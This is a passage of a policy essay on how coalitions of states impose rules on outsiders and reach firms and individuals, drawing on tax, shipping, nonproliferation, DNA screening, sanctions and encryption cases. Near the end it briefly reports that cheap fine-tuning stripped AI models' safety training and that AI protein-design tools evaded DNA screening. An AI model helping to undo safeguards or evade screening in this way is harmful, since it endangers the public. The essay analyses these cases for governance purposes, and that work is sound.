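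Governments gave up the power to tax American groups' profits in other countries when nobody else taxed them. They can still tax profits earned at home, so the Tax Justice Network's *OECD collapse will lock in countries' tax losses to US firms* goes too far when it accuses them of forfeiting their right to tax businesses inside their own borders. Bruegel thinks that EU countries had large enough markets to use the power they gave up, and that the unanimity requirement gave them an argument for refusing to change the rules. In August 2025, after governments had given way, Trump still threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

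### The charge on emissions from ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that writes the rules for shipping, has 176 members with one vote each. Its Net-Zero Framework was therefore a wide agreement from the start. *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?* (Zaritsky and Patrick, 2026) describes how it would work. Large ships would have to meet two limits on the emissions from their fuel, both tightening every year. A ship that missed the stricter limit would pay into a fund, and one that also missed the looser limit would pay more. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and compensate poorer countries for higher transport costs.

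The 2025 draft set initial prices of $100 a tonne for emissions between the two limits and $380 a tonne for emissions above the looser limit. A ship with 1,000 tonnes in the first range and 500 in the second would owe $290,000, though it could cover part of that by buying credits from cleaner ships.

In April 2025 American diplomats walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against the framework's supporters, but 63 delegations still endorsed it. Before the October meeting on formal adoption, the United States threatened supporters with sanctions and visa restrictions, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Adoption required two-thirds of the treaty parties that voted. Saudi Arabia then proposed a one-year postponement, which needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49.

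A year later the American position had hardened. Laura DiBella, chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, said that any alternative must exclude a carbon tax and an IMO fund and accept liquefied natural gas as a fuel, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026). The commission estimated that the framework would cost shipping between $53 billion and $265 billion a year. Zaritsky and Patrick put the cost to Americans at only about $15 a person per year by 2030. They attribute the American objection mainly to the idea of a tax that the US Treasury neither collects nor spends. The United States is also the largest exporter of liquefied natural gas.

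According to MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026), DiBella warned the states with the largest ship registries that supporting the framework could cost them "billions of dollars". Targeting these states made sense because countries with half the world's merchant tonnage can block an amendment of this kind by objecting, even after the IMO adopts it. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands alone register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage.

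On 4 December 2026 the IMO's members put off the decision again. They left with a three-page outline, a one-day session planned for 8 April 2027 and further talks that October, as reported in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). No charge can now start before 2030. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline is weaker than the framework. The outline replaces the two limits with a single limit that would split in two at an unspecified date. It would also let companies invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund, so a company could earn a return on the money it owed for missing its target.

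The EU, China, Brazil and the small island states supported the original framework. But each government faced the American threat separately, while the benefit of supporting the framework would be spread across the world. The United States was using an external penalty to prevent a rule, the same instrument that Nordhaus would give a climate club.

### Choosing a response

The outsider best able to resist is often the one whose compliance matters most, because a large economy does much of what the rule is meant to control and buys a great deal from the club's members. The minimum tax fits this pattern, since many of the largest multinationals are American. Shipping fits it less well, because the United States registers few ships. The framework could have covered most shipping emissions without those ships, but the United States could still punish the countries that register the rest.

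Falkner (2015) predicted in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?* that climate clubs would fail to coerce reluctant great powers. One of his examples is the EU's plan to charge foreign airlines for their emissions, which the United States, China and India opposed. The EU suspended the charge on intercontinental flights in 2012. The tax exemption supports Falkner's prediction, though Türkiye's new climate law suggests that smaller trading partners respond differently.

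Suppose enforcing a rule against one outsider is worth $5 billion a year to the members, and retaliation would cost them $20 billion. Enforcement pays only if the chance of retaliation is below a quarter. Members should also consider that giving way to one threat encourages the next. They can make retaliation less likely by agreeing in advance to share losses and respond together. A 2023 EU law allows the bloc to answer economic coercion with tariffs and other restrictions, but the EU did not use it over section 899.

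| Response | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | The outsider would lose more from a dispute than the members | Retaliation costs more than the outsider's compliance is worth |
| Exempt | The rule achieves most of its aim without the outsider | The outsider's firms gain an advantage and other states ask for the same |
| Compensate | The outsider is poor or faces unusually high costs | Governments exaggerate their costs or wait for a better offer |
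| Redesign | Members can apply the rule on their own territory, or the outsider objects only to the method | The new rule is too weak to achieve its aim |

The domestic top-up tax is a good redesign because it applies where the profit arises and so works without the cooperation of the company's home country. A club could look for a similar point of control before a dispute starts. But exempting an outsider that could cause a catastrophe on its own defeats the purpose of a rule meant to prevent one.

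### What trade law allows

A club that taxes outsiders' goods will usually need an exception from the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under Article I of the WTO's main agreement on goods, a WTO member must give every other member's products the best treatment it gives to similar products from any country. Article II sets ceilings on tariffs. A 5% penalty duty on outsiders' steel breaks Article I, and also Article II if it takes the total duty above the ceiling. Article XI restricts bans on imports and exports, so supplier groups will usually need an exception too. A border charge may be easier to defend, because Article III lets a government tax imports as heavily as its own products.

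The environmental exception, Article XX, covers measures necessary to protect life or health. It also covers measures "relating to" the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, if the government also restricts production or consumption at home. Either kind of measure must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries in the same conditions, or be a disguised restriction on trade.

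The leading case concerned an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the United States, partly because it had pressed other countries to copy its own method and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then agreed to accept other programmes that worked about as well as its own, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

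The security exception, Article XXI, lets a government do what it considers necessary for its essential security in matters such as nuclear materials and arms, or during a war or other international emergency. The United States maintains that each government judges this for itself. In 2019 a WTO panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed, found that one did, and ruled for Russia in a dispute over goods from Ukraine crossing Russian territory. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. Controls on nuclear equipment fit the exception well. Controls on chips are harder to classify because chips have so many civilian uses, and a climate club could hardly rely on the exception.

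Two complaints could test these rules. China challenged the American chip controls in December 2022, and Russia challenged the EU's carbon border charge in May 2025. A ruling may not settle much, because the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, when the United States was refusing to approve new ones. A government that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved, as the United States did over steel. Trade law therefore helps outsiders justify a complaint more than it helps them stop a determined club.

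Mavroidis and Tarr, in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, propose a club that they believe could start without amending WTO law. Nordhaus would have governments amend it, but Mavroidis and Tarr point out that the two amendments so far took about twenty years each. Members would commit to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, with targets every five years. They would impose high tariffs and export taxes on carbon-intensive products traded with non-members, plus a surcharge of up to 10% on most other imports from non-members. Members that missed their targets would face tariffs too. Rich members would pay into a fund for poorer ones, and developing countries with low emissions could have until 2055 to reach net zero.

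Their legal case rests on Article XX. They cite a WTO ruling on palm oil that treated limits on greenhouse gases as conservation of an exhaustible resource. They also let each country choose its own method of cutting emissions, as the shrimp decisions require.

The general surcharge looks like the weak point. The shrimp ban applied to the product whose production killed turtles, whereas a 10% surcharge on shoes does nothing to make shoes cleaner and works only by pressuring the exporter's government. A panel might accept that such pressure serves conservation, but this would stretch the exception considerably. Mavroidis and Tarr acknowledge that some legal questions are unsettled, and that the club may need the United States to join or at least not take countermeasures, which no ruling can guarantee.

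### Joining a club one would rather not have

A lawful penalty can still be unfair to people who had no say in the rule. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber explained in *Ruling the World* (2000) why a government's formal consent may mean little. Some states have what he called "go-it-alone power", the ability to start an arrangement without the others and thereby remove everyone's option of carrying on as before.

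Suppose a country's position is worth 10 before a club exists. Once the club forms, that falls to 6 if the country stays out and 8 if it joins. It joins, but is still 2 worse off than before the club existed. Gruber's examples include Mexico, which sought a trade agreement with the United States after Canada had signed one in 1988. In his account, Mexico's leaders would have preferred the earlier situation, but they did not need to be threatened into seeking an agreement because they could not let Canadian firms have better access to the American market than Mexican firms had.

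A long list of members is poor evidence that a club benefits them all. A designer should compare each outsider's position inside the club with its position before the club existed. In Nordhaus's model, every region gains from a moderate common carbon price compared with no cooperation, but a club can demand much more. Governments can also misjudge the comparison, as the tax windfalls in Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda suggest. An outsider's objection is a reason to check the figures, but it may be mistaken.

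Falkner distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from a fair and inclusive procedure, from output legitimacy, which comes from results. He discusses a proposal by the political theorist Robyn Eckersley to combine them in a climate council of between eight and 23 members. It would include the most capable countries, those most responsible for climate change and those most vulnerable to it. They would negotiate first, then ask the full membership of the UN climate convention to approve the result. Falkner doubts that this would break the deadlock in climate negotiations, because the council would contain the same opposing interests and countries outside it would still resent decisions made without them.

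The shipping talks support his doubts about large forums, since a body where every member has a vote has not yet produced a charge. But they also show that equal votes do not guarantee a fair procedure, because a small state that expects sanctions if it votes one way is less free to choose than the voting rules imply.

Founders may also use a club to preserve their lead. They can write a rule around technology that their companies already own, or change the entry conditions whenever a rival meets them. A founding advantage can last for decades. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have held vetoes since 1945, and no amendment to the UN Charter can take effect unless all five ratify it. A club without such formal privileges could become almost as hard to change if only its founders can propose new rules.

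### When outsiders are harming others

Defenders of clubs can reply that outsiders also harm others without their consent. Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state, never agreed to the emissions that threaten its territory. Its minister Simon Kofe said after the December meeting that his country might go to the International Court of Justice. If staying out means continuing to harm Tuvalu, an outsider's lack of a vote is not enough to exempt it from the club's rules.

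This is a strong defence, but it justifies only penalties that bear some relation to the harm. Nordhaus's 2% tariff passes this test, since it would cost the United States less than the damage the country did abroad by staying out. A small country, though, might export $5 billion of goods to the members and be able to cut its emissions by a million tonnes a year. If each tonne does $100 of harm, staying out does $100 million of damage, but a 10% surcharge could cost the country up to $500 million.

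Members also weaken their case if they keep the money they collect from outsiders. The EU's border charge does not compensate Tuvalu, whereas the shipping fund would have sent at least some money to poorer countries. Founders that have caused the most damage have a particularly weak claim to money from countries that have caused little.

With dangerous technologies, the harm may be only a risk, and the founders may be the ones who estimate it. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises ask others to go without weapons they keep themselves. Further proliferation may well be dangerous for everyone, which is a good reason for the rule but does not explain why those five should be exempt forever. Preventing harm cannot justify the rules of a club that mainly serves its members' commercial interests. An outsider that sells minerals more cheaply than the members would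 like has not harmed them in a way that justifies imposing rules on it.

### Safeguards for outsiders

A club can reduce these problems without giving every outsider a veto. Most of the measures below also make the penalty more effective, because an outsider has more reason to comply if it trusts the club to keep its side of the bargain.

The club should publish in advance what an outsider must do to avoid or end a penalty, and give reasons when it decides that the outsider has not done it. The Financial Action Task Force does part of this by agreeing on an action plan with each country on its grey list. An independent panel could hear appeals, so that the founders do not judge their own rivals.

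Any state that meets the criteria should be able to join and vote on future rules. A state that joins without a vote escapes the penalty on non-members but remains permanently subject to the founders' rules.

The club should help poorer countries pay the costs of complying, as the ozone treaty did. It should make money available soon after a country commits and tie later payments to results. If the club raises its offer to countries that hold out, others will learn to wait.

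**Credit for equivalent rules.** An outsider should escape the penalty if its own policy achieves as much as the club's rules, even by a different method. The ozone treaty offered this exemption to non-parties that followed its controls. The test must compare results, or a powerful state can get credit for a policy that achieves much less. The American minimum tax received an exemption even though it lets companies average high and low tax rates across countries, which the global rules forbid.

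The countries behind the minimum tax have agreed to review the American exemption in 2029, according to the Government of Ireland's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026). A review has little effect without consequences, so members could decide beforehand that the exemption will lapse if, say, companies move more than a certain share of profits to low-tax countries.

**Expiry dates.** If a penalty expires unless members renew it, they have to justify it again, but renewal can become a formality. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. Short terms also discourage firms from investing in compliance. A club could make its rule permanent but let its penalties and the founders' special rights expire after perhaps ten years unless renewed, with every state that complies voting on renewal.

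These safeguards restrain the founders only if somebody can enforce them. A large member can ignore an appeal panel just as it can ignore a WTO ruling. Smaller founders may therefore be the best protection, if the club needs their banks, ports or factories to impose penalties.

### The danger of lasting domination

A world government would have no outsiders, so it could give everyone a vote and access to the same courts, which a club denies to non-members. But if the government became tyrannical, no independent state would remain to oppose it or take in its opponents. Immanuel Kant preferred separate states to a universal monarchy in 1795 for a similar reason. He feared that such a monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy.

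A club seems less likely than a world government to dominate everyone permanently, because members and outsiders have more ways to escape its rules. Members keep their own armies and parliaments, and any of them can leave or stop collecting the penalty. Outsiders can trade with one another and build alternatives, as Russia and China have done with payment systems. The minimum tax shows that one strong outsider can win an exemption within months.

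The United States could threaten France and Germany with a retaliatory tax, but Haiti has no such option against the countries that put it on the grey list. A small state might have more influence under a democratic world government than it has over a club's rules today.

The danger also grows with the importance of what the club controls. A tariff club takes away part of an outsider's trade. A club that alone held a technology every economy or army needed could dictate terms on unrelated matters, and might stop others from ever acquiring the technology. It would have much of the power of a world government but no duty to the people it ruled. The founders of such a club should put safeguards in place before they gain the advantage, because they will have little reason to accept them afterwards.

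## Making the rules reach firms and individuals

A government that gives in to a club still has to make its own companies and citizens obey the club's rules. If it cannot, the club has changed the country's laws without reducing the danger the rules were meant to address.

### Why pressure on a state can miss its target

Some governments have too little control over firms and individuals to pass the pressure on to them. Haiti is still on the financial grey list, but armed gangs hold most of Port-au-Prince, and making the government poorer will not help it police them.

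Companies can also move. When Dubai tightened checks on goods passing through its port, under pressure from the United States and others, traffickers turned to Malaysian ports, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. A club therefore has to cover the places a business could move to as well as where it operates now.

A penalty on a whole country also costs each person in it very little. Suppose a tariff costs a country of 50 million people $500 million a year, and one of them makes $1 million a year by breaking the club's rule. That person's share of the cost is about $10. The government has a reason to stop the rule-breaker, but the rule-breaker has almost no reason to stop voluntarily, and someone willing to die for a cause has even less reason.

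A club can try to reach firms and individuals by obliging governments to pass and enforce laws, working through suppliers or ports that rule-breakers need, penalising rule-breakers by name, or sending police and navies after them.

### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya without asking any government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group to approve the sales. His network divided the work among private workshops and trading companies. *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford 2005) describes one of them, SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering firm that made thousands of aluminium centrifuge parts. In October 2003 the authorities found these parts being shipped to Libya on the *BBC China*.

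Malaysia had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but not the suppliers' group. Its police concluded that SCOPE had broken no Malaysian law, because the country's nuclear licensing act did not cover the parts. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) point out that the network also recruited suppliers in member states, so joining the group might not have been enough. But Blackford argues that the group's controls had some effect, because without them Iran and Libya might have bought the equipment from established suppliers and not needed Khan.

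The UN Security Council responded on 28 April 2004 with Resolution 1540. According to Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), the vote was unanimous and the resolution binds every UN member, although it does not authorise force. States accept the Council's authority when they join the UN, so its fifteen members could make a rule for everyone else, which no club can do.

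The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* forbids states to support private groups or individuals who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against such people, and to control borders, exports and goods in transit. At least on paper, this closed the gap that Malaysia's police had described. But Blackford notes that the resolution does not list the goods it covers or define an adequate system, and that nobody can show a system is inadequate until something has gone wrong.

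The record of implementation is mostly paperwork. By March 2023, nearly nineteen years after the resolution, 185 states had sent the Council's 1540 Committee a first report on their laws and eight had not. Only 38 had submitted a voluntary action plan. The committee also records each country's measures in its *1540 Matrices*, which carry a warning that they are not a tool for measuring compliance. The official record therefore cannot show how many governments would catch another SCOPE.

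Malaysia is among the better cases. It passed comprehensive export controls in 2010, six years after the scandal. The resolution gave the United States a standard to cite, but Malaysia met it mainly because its leadership changed and because the United States and others offered political and economic benefits.

Elsewhere, Khan's methods still work. RUSI's *AQ Khan is Dead* observes that lawyers, accountants and company-formation agents, who can set up front companies for smugglers, often fall outside the rules on financial crime. In a 2020 survey it cites, only 57% of compliance professionals knew the warning signs of payments for weapons programmes. RUSI also reports that the Financial Action Task Force now requires countries to assess the risk of such payments. Governments that do badly therefore face a routine penalty, which Resolution 1540 does not provide.

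### Ports as checkpoints

Shipowners can register a ship in almost any country, and that country, the flag state, has the main responsibility for its safety. An owner who wants to save money can choose a flag state that rarely checks. But governments can also inspect foreign ships in their ports. IMO's *Port State Control* explains that a government that has accepted an international safety convention may apply it to any foreign ship in its ports, on the principle that no ship should get more favourable treatment. A ship therefore has to meet the standard even if its flag state never accepted the convention.

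A port inspector checks a ship's certificates and looks more closely if something seems wrong. The port can hold a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. If a cargo ship earns $20,000 a day and the port holds it for five days, the owner loses $100,000 and still has to pay for the repairs.

Nine regional groups share this work. The Paris MoU, which covers Europe and the north Atlantic, carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Inspectors found faults in 60% of inspections, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans. The group also ranks flag states on three years of results. Inspections led to detention 1.3% of the time for Norwegian ships and 32% of the time for Cameroonian ships. Only ships from well-ranked flags can qualify as low-risk, which means fewer inspections. This gives careful owners a reason to avoid bad registries and puts pressure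 on flag states to improve them.

It is harder to show that the inspections make the sea safer. The group for Asia and the Pacific, which inspected 19,980 ships in 2025, cites as evidence of success a falling accident rate that correlates strongly with its detention rate, according to IAPH's *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But the group is judging its own work, and better ships and navigation equipment would also have reduced accidents. In the European group, the share of inspections that end in detention rose from 3% in 2019 to 4.2% in 2025, which could mean that ships got worse or that inspectors got better at choosing which ones to inspect.

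Inspectors cannot board a ship that never calls at their ports. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships now pass along its members' coasts without stopping, as much of the shadow fleet that carries Russian oil does. Many such ships also claim a nationality they do not have. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026) reports that the International Maritime Organization's list of falsely flagged ships grew from 470 to 580 in the first half of 2026. Of the roughly 430 tankers in the Iranian oil trade, 62% fly a false flag.

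A false flag is risky for a ship's owner because any country's navy may board a ship that has no nationality. After European governments used this power more often and honest registries expelled suspect ships, about 60 tankers moved to the Russian flag in the first half of 2026. ICDS's *Under the Russian Flag* (2026) notes that reflagging removes coastal states' most effective legal ground for acting. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?* adds that Russia used to benefit from keeping its distance from these ships. The pressure has made Russia answerable for them, but a European coastguard that stops one now risks a confrontation with the Russian navy.

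### Screening orders for DNA

Anyone who wanted to build a dangerous virus from its published genetic sequence would need the DNA, and most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies. These companies can compare each order with known pathogen sequences and check who the customer is. Members of an industry association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, do this voluntarily and supply about 80% of the world market.

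That figure overstates the protection, because a determined buyer can look for a company in the other 20%. The companies that do screen also miss orders they should catch. In one test, a team at MIT used simple disguises to obtain fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 suppliers. A 2025 paper in *Science*, described in WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening* (2026), found that AI protein-design software could produce variants of dangerous proteins that screening tools did not reliably detect. The researchers' software patches caught most of them, but about 3% of the variants most likely to work still got through.

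The companies face the same free-riding problem as states. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) notes that companies that do not screen have lower costs, so the market favours them. This explains why a DNA supplier writing in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* asks the government to regulate its own industry. The cost of screening is modest, and ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says that free tools have reduced it further. ARI also argues that regulation would not entrench a few large firms, because the market is competitive and fragmented. But this fragmentation makes a club's rules harder to enforce, since every small supplier needs supervision.

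No country legally required DNA synthesis screening when *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2024 the United States made screening a condition of federal research funding, but sources disagree about whether the condition still applies after an executive order of May 2025. The article says that the order suspended the condition and that nothing replaced it, while ARI maintains that companies serving federally funded researchers must still screen. Either way, a company that sells only to private customers does not have to screen.

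A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that it would cover every company that sells to American customers, and that auditors would test the screening with disguised orders. Foreign companies would then have to screen or lose a very large market. A club could go further and require them to screen all their orders, since an attacker may live outside the member states. Its rules would also have to cover the benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA, because these could eventually remove the need for a supplier.

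### Penalties on named people and companies

A government can freeze the assets of a person or company and forbid its own citizens to deal with them. It can also put a company on a trade blacklist, so that suppliers need permission to sell to it. These measures work best against a large business that cannot do without the club's goods. In April 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American components because ZTE had broken the terms of an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE had stopped its main operations. By July it had agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, replace its board and accept American monitors, and the United States had lifted the ban.

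People with no foreign assets lose much less, and small companies can reopen under another name. Software with no owner is even harder to penalise, as the US Treasury found when it imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash.

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay identical sums into a shared pool. They can later withdraw the money to a new address by proving cryptographically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. If a thousand people have paid in, an observer with no other clues has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit.

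In August 2022 the Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Several users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the judges reasoned that property is something a person can own and so keep others from using. Nobody had been able to alter the core programs, switch them off or exclude anyone from them since the developers gave up their power to do so in 2020, so the judges concluded that the programs were not property. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its list in March 2025.

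The ruling was narrow because it interpreted one statute, which Congress could amend, and applied only to programs that nobody controls. The authorities could still prosecute the people who wrote them. A Dutch court sentenced one developer to more than five years in prison for money laundering in 2024. In 2025 a New York jury convicted another of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, but could not agree on more serious charges.

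Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that activity on Tornado Cash dropped immediately after the sanctions and stayed lower. But North Korean hackers were using it again in 2024, while the sanctions were still in force. The sanctions worked best on people with a reputation or a bank account to protect, who were not the people the Treasury was most worried about.

### Interception and prosecution

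Governments can also act together to stop a shipment or arrest an offender. In December 2002, Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen but had to let it go because no law forbade the sale. After this, governments set up the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction.

Countries that endorse the initiative promise to search suspicious ships in their own waters or under their own flags, and to share intelligence. The initiative gives them no new right to board foreign ships on the high seas. The United States has obtained some boarding rights through agreements with the largest ship registries. Under its agreement with Liberia, American officers may board a suspect Liberian ship if Liberia does not reply to a request within two hours.

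More than a hundred states now endorse the initiative, though China does not. Its results are hard to judge because governments keep most operations secret. American officials counted eleven successes in one nine-month period in 2004 and 2005 but gave few details. Many people credit the seizure of the *BBC China*'s cargo with persuading Libya to reveal much more about its nuclear programme. Blackford notes, however, that American officials have given conflicting accounts of whether the initiative was responsible for that seizure. Libya had also been negotiating with Britain and the United States for months by then. The seizure was possible only because the goods were physical and intelligence agencies knew what was in the crates.

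Ransomware gangs, which ship no goods, break into computer networks, lock the files and demand payment, usually in cryptocurrency. In 2021 the United States gathered about 30 countries in the Counter Ransomware Initiative, which had 68 members by late 2024. Members share information about attacks, trace payments and help one another respond. Most have pledged that their government institutions will not pay ransoms.

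Police in some of the same countries have had success against ransomware gangs. In February 2024 British, American and other investigators took over the servers of LockBit, then the most active gang. They froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine, and recovered keys that let victims unlock their files. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments worldwide fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Police raids were one cause, but more victims also had backups and refused to pay. But the gangs named more victims on their websites in 2024 than in any earlier year, so the fall in income did not mean fewer attacks.

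LockBit had a new website running within a week. Investigators identified its leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. But Russia does not extradite its citizens, and a club can do little about a criminal whose own government finds him useful or harmless. Russia did arrest several members of another gang at American request in January 2022, but that cooperation ended when it invaded Ukraine the next month.

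### When people can copy the capability

All these methods weaken when the dangerous thing is information. The clearest precedent is the American attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s. Companies could sell strong encryption at home, but exported versions generally had to use keys of no more than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French student with access to some 120 computers took eight days to find one by trying them in turn. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could use would have taken 2^88 times as long.

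Strong encryption was already available abroad. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP, and copies soon spread over the internet. The federal government investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, because the controls did not cover printed text, and readers in other countries could scan it back into a computer. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries.

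The encryption controls affected people abroad who used whatever came with their software, since American companies shipped weakened browsers there. The controls did little to stop anyone with a reason to look for stronger encryption. They also left behind a flaw that researchers discovered in 2015, which let attackers trick many websites into falling back on the old export-grade keys.

Open-weight AI models are just as easy to copy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs let people run smaller ones on a home computer. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo this training. One experiment that Gomes cites broke a commercial model's safety training with ten hostile examples, for less than 20 cents. Britain's AI Security Institute found that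 a few dozen examples could do this within minutes.

Gomes concludes that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people towards models and suppliers that nobody monitors. He would build safeguards into chips that could record or limit what the chips run. He also points out that closed models are vulnerable, since the 20-cent attack worked on one through its developer's own retraining service. But a company that runs a closed model can inspect retraining requests, refuse them and close accounts, whereas nobody can do this for a model on someone's own computer. Gomes's case is strongest for models that people have already downloaded. It is weaker for a more dangerous, unreleased model, because keeping that one closed still denies it to almost everyone. His safeguards would also take years to matter, because the chips people already own would not have them.

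A developer can make a model less dangerous before release by leaving harmful material out of its training, which lasts longer than teaching it to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that a model trained without dangerous biology withstood much more retraining, although it could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt. In October 2026 Moonshot tried something similar, keeping material on cyberattacks out of the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model scored 81% on Moonshot's hacking test and would otherwise have scored 90.5%. Since K3 had scored 33%, the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement, perhaps because so much of hacking is ordinary programming. Moonshot published the model's weights in November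 and cannot withdraw them.

Criminals are already using models of this kind. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, and others bought illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies would not affect them, because it applies to very large users and running a finished model takes far less computing power. The agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. For now, defence protects people from these attackers better than any control on supply, though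 that would not be true of a capability for which no defence exists.

### Six conditions for reach

A club can stop a private actor by denying it the means to act or by imposing consequences severe enough to deter it. Denying the means works only if the actor needs a continuing supply, there are few providers, and those providers can identify their users. The supply must be continuing because the club can't control what the actor does after a single purchase or download.

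As with supplier groups, each extra provider gives a buyer another chance to get a dangerous order filled. If each provider independently spots 95% of such orders, a buyer who tries one provider succeeds 5% of the time, and a buyer who tries ten succeeds 40% of the time. Telling other providers which orders they have refused brings the success rate back towards 5%, but only if every provider takes part.

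Making the act too costly also requires three things. Investigators must be able to attribute the act to someone, that person must care about the punishment, and a government must be able and willing to impose it. An actor who expects to gain G from breaking the rule, and who would lose L if punished, will refrain if the probability of punishment, q, is high enough that

q × L > G.

A hacker who expects to make $1 million and would regard prison as a $5 million loss will stop only if the chance of prison exceeds 20%. In a country that shelters hackers, that chance is close to zero. Someone who does not mind dying sees almost no loss in being punished, so no amount of police work will deter them. Capable governments also help deny people the means to do harm, because someone has to force reluctant providers to check their customers.

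The table scores the cases against these conditions. The scores are rough judgements.

| Case | Continuing need for supply | Few providers | Identifiable users | Attributable acts | Deterrable actors | Able and willing governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships that call at inspected ports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tankers that avoid those ports | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
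| Centrifuge parts | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Made-to-order DNA | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Ransomware | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Tornado Cash | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Encryption in the 1990s | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Open-weight models after release | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

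Adding up the scores would be misleading, because one missing condition can defeat a whole approach. It does not help that only a few companies make such models if an attacker already has a copy of one. Punishment also fails if investigators identify the hacker but no government will arrest them.

A club could improve matters most in made-to-order DNA, because buyers still need suppliers and governments can fix the main weaknesses. They could make screening compulsory, have companies share records of the orders they refuse, and penalise countries that host companies that do not screen. Penalising host countries is an ordinary use of a club, and to avoid the penalty a government would only have to supervise some businesses on its territory, which most governments can do.

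If people can copy a product, the club has to act before its release, while the developer still controls the only copies. When a developer keeps an AI model on its own computers and sells access, users continue to depend on it for supply, and it can identify them if it chooses to. Once the weights are public, the club can use only punishment and defence.

Even good controls may leave too many people who could cause a catastrophe. Suppose that a thousand people each have a 0.1% chance of causing one in any year. If screening stops 90% of them and the threat of prison deters half of the rest, 50 remain. By the formula for residual risk, the yearly chance of a catastrophe falls from 63% to about 5%. The true figure would probably be higher, because those 50 are likely to be the most determined.

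## Applying the steps to clubs proposed for advanced AI

Researchers have designed several clubs for advanced AI, but governments have not founded any of them. The United States and its allies already use one of the same tools, chip controls, on China, but China cannot get those controls lifted by following a safety rule. All three designs below include a way for outsiders to join.

### Three designs

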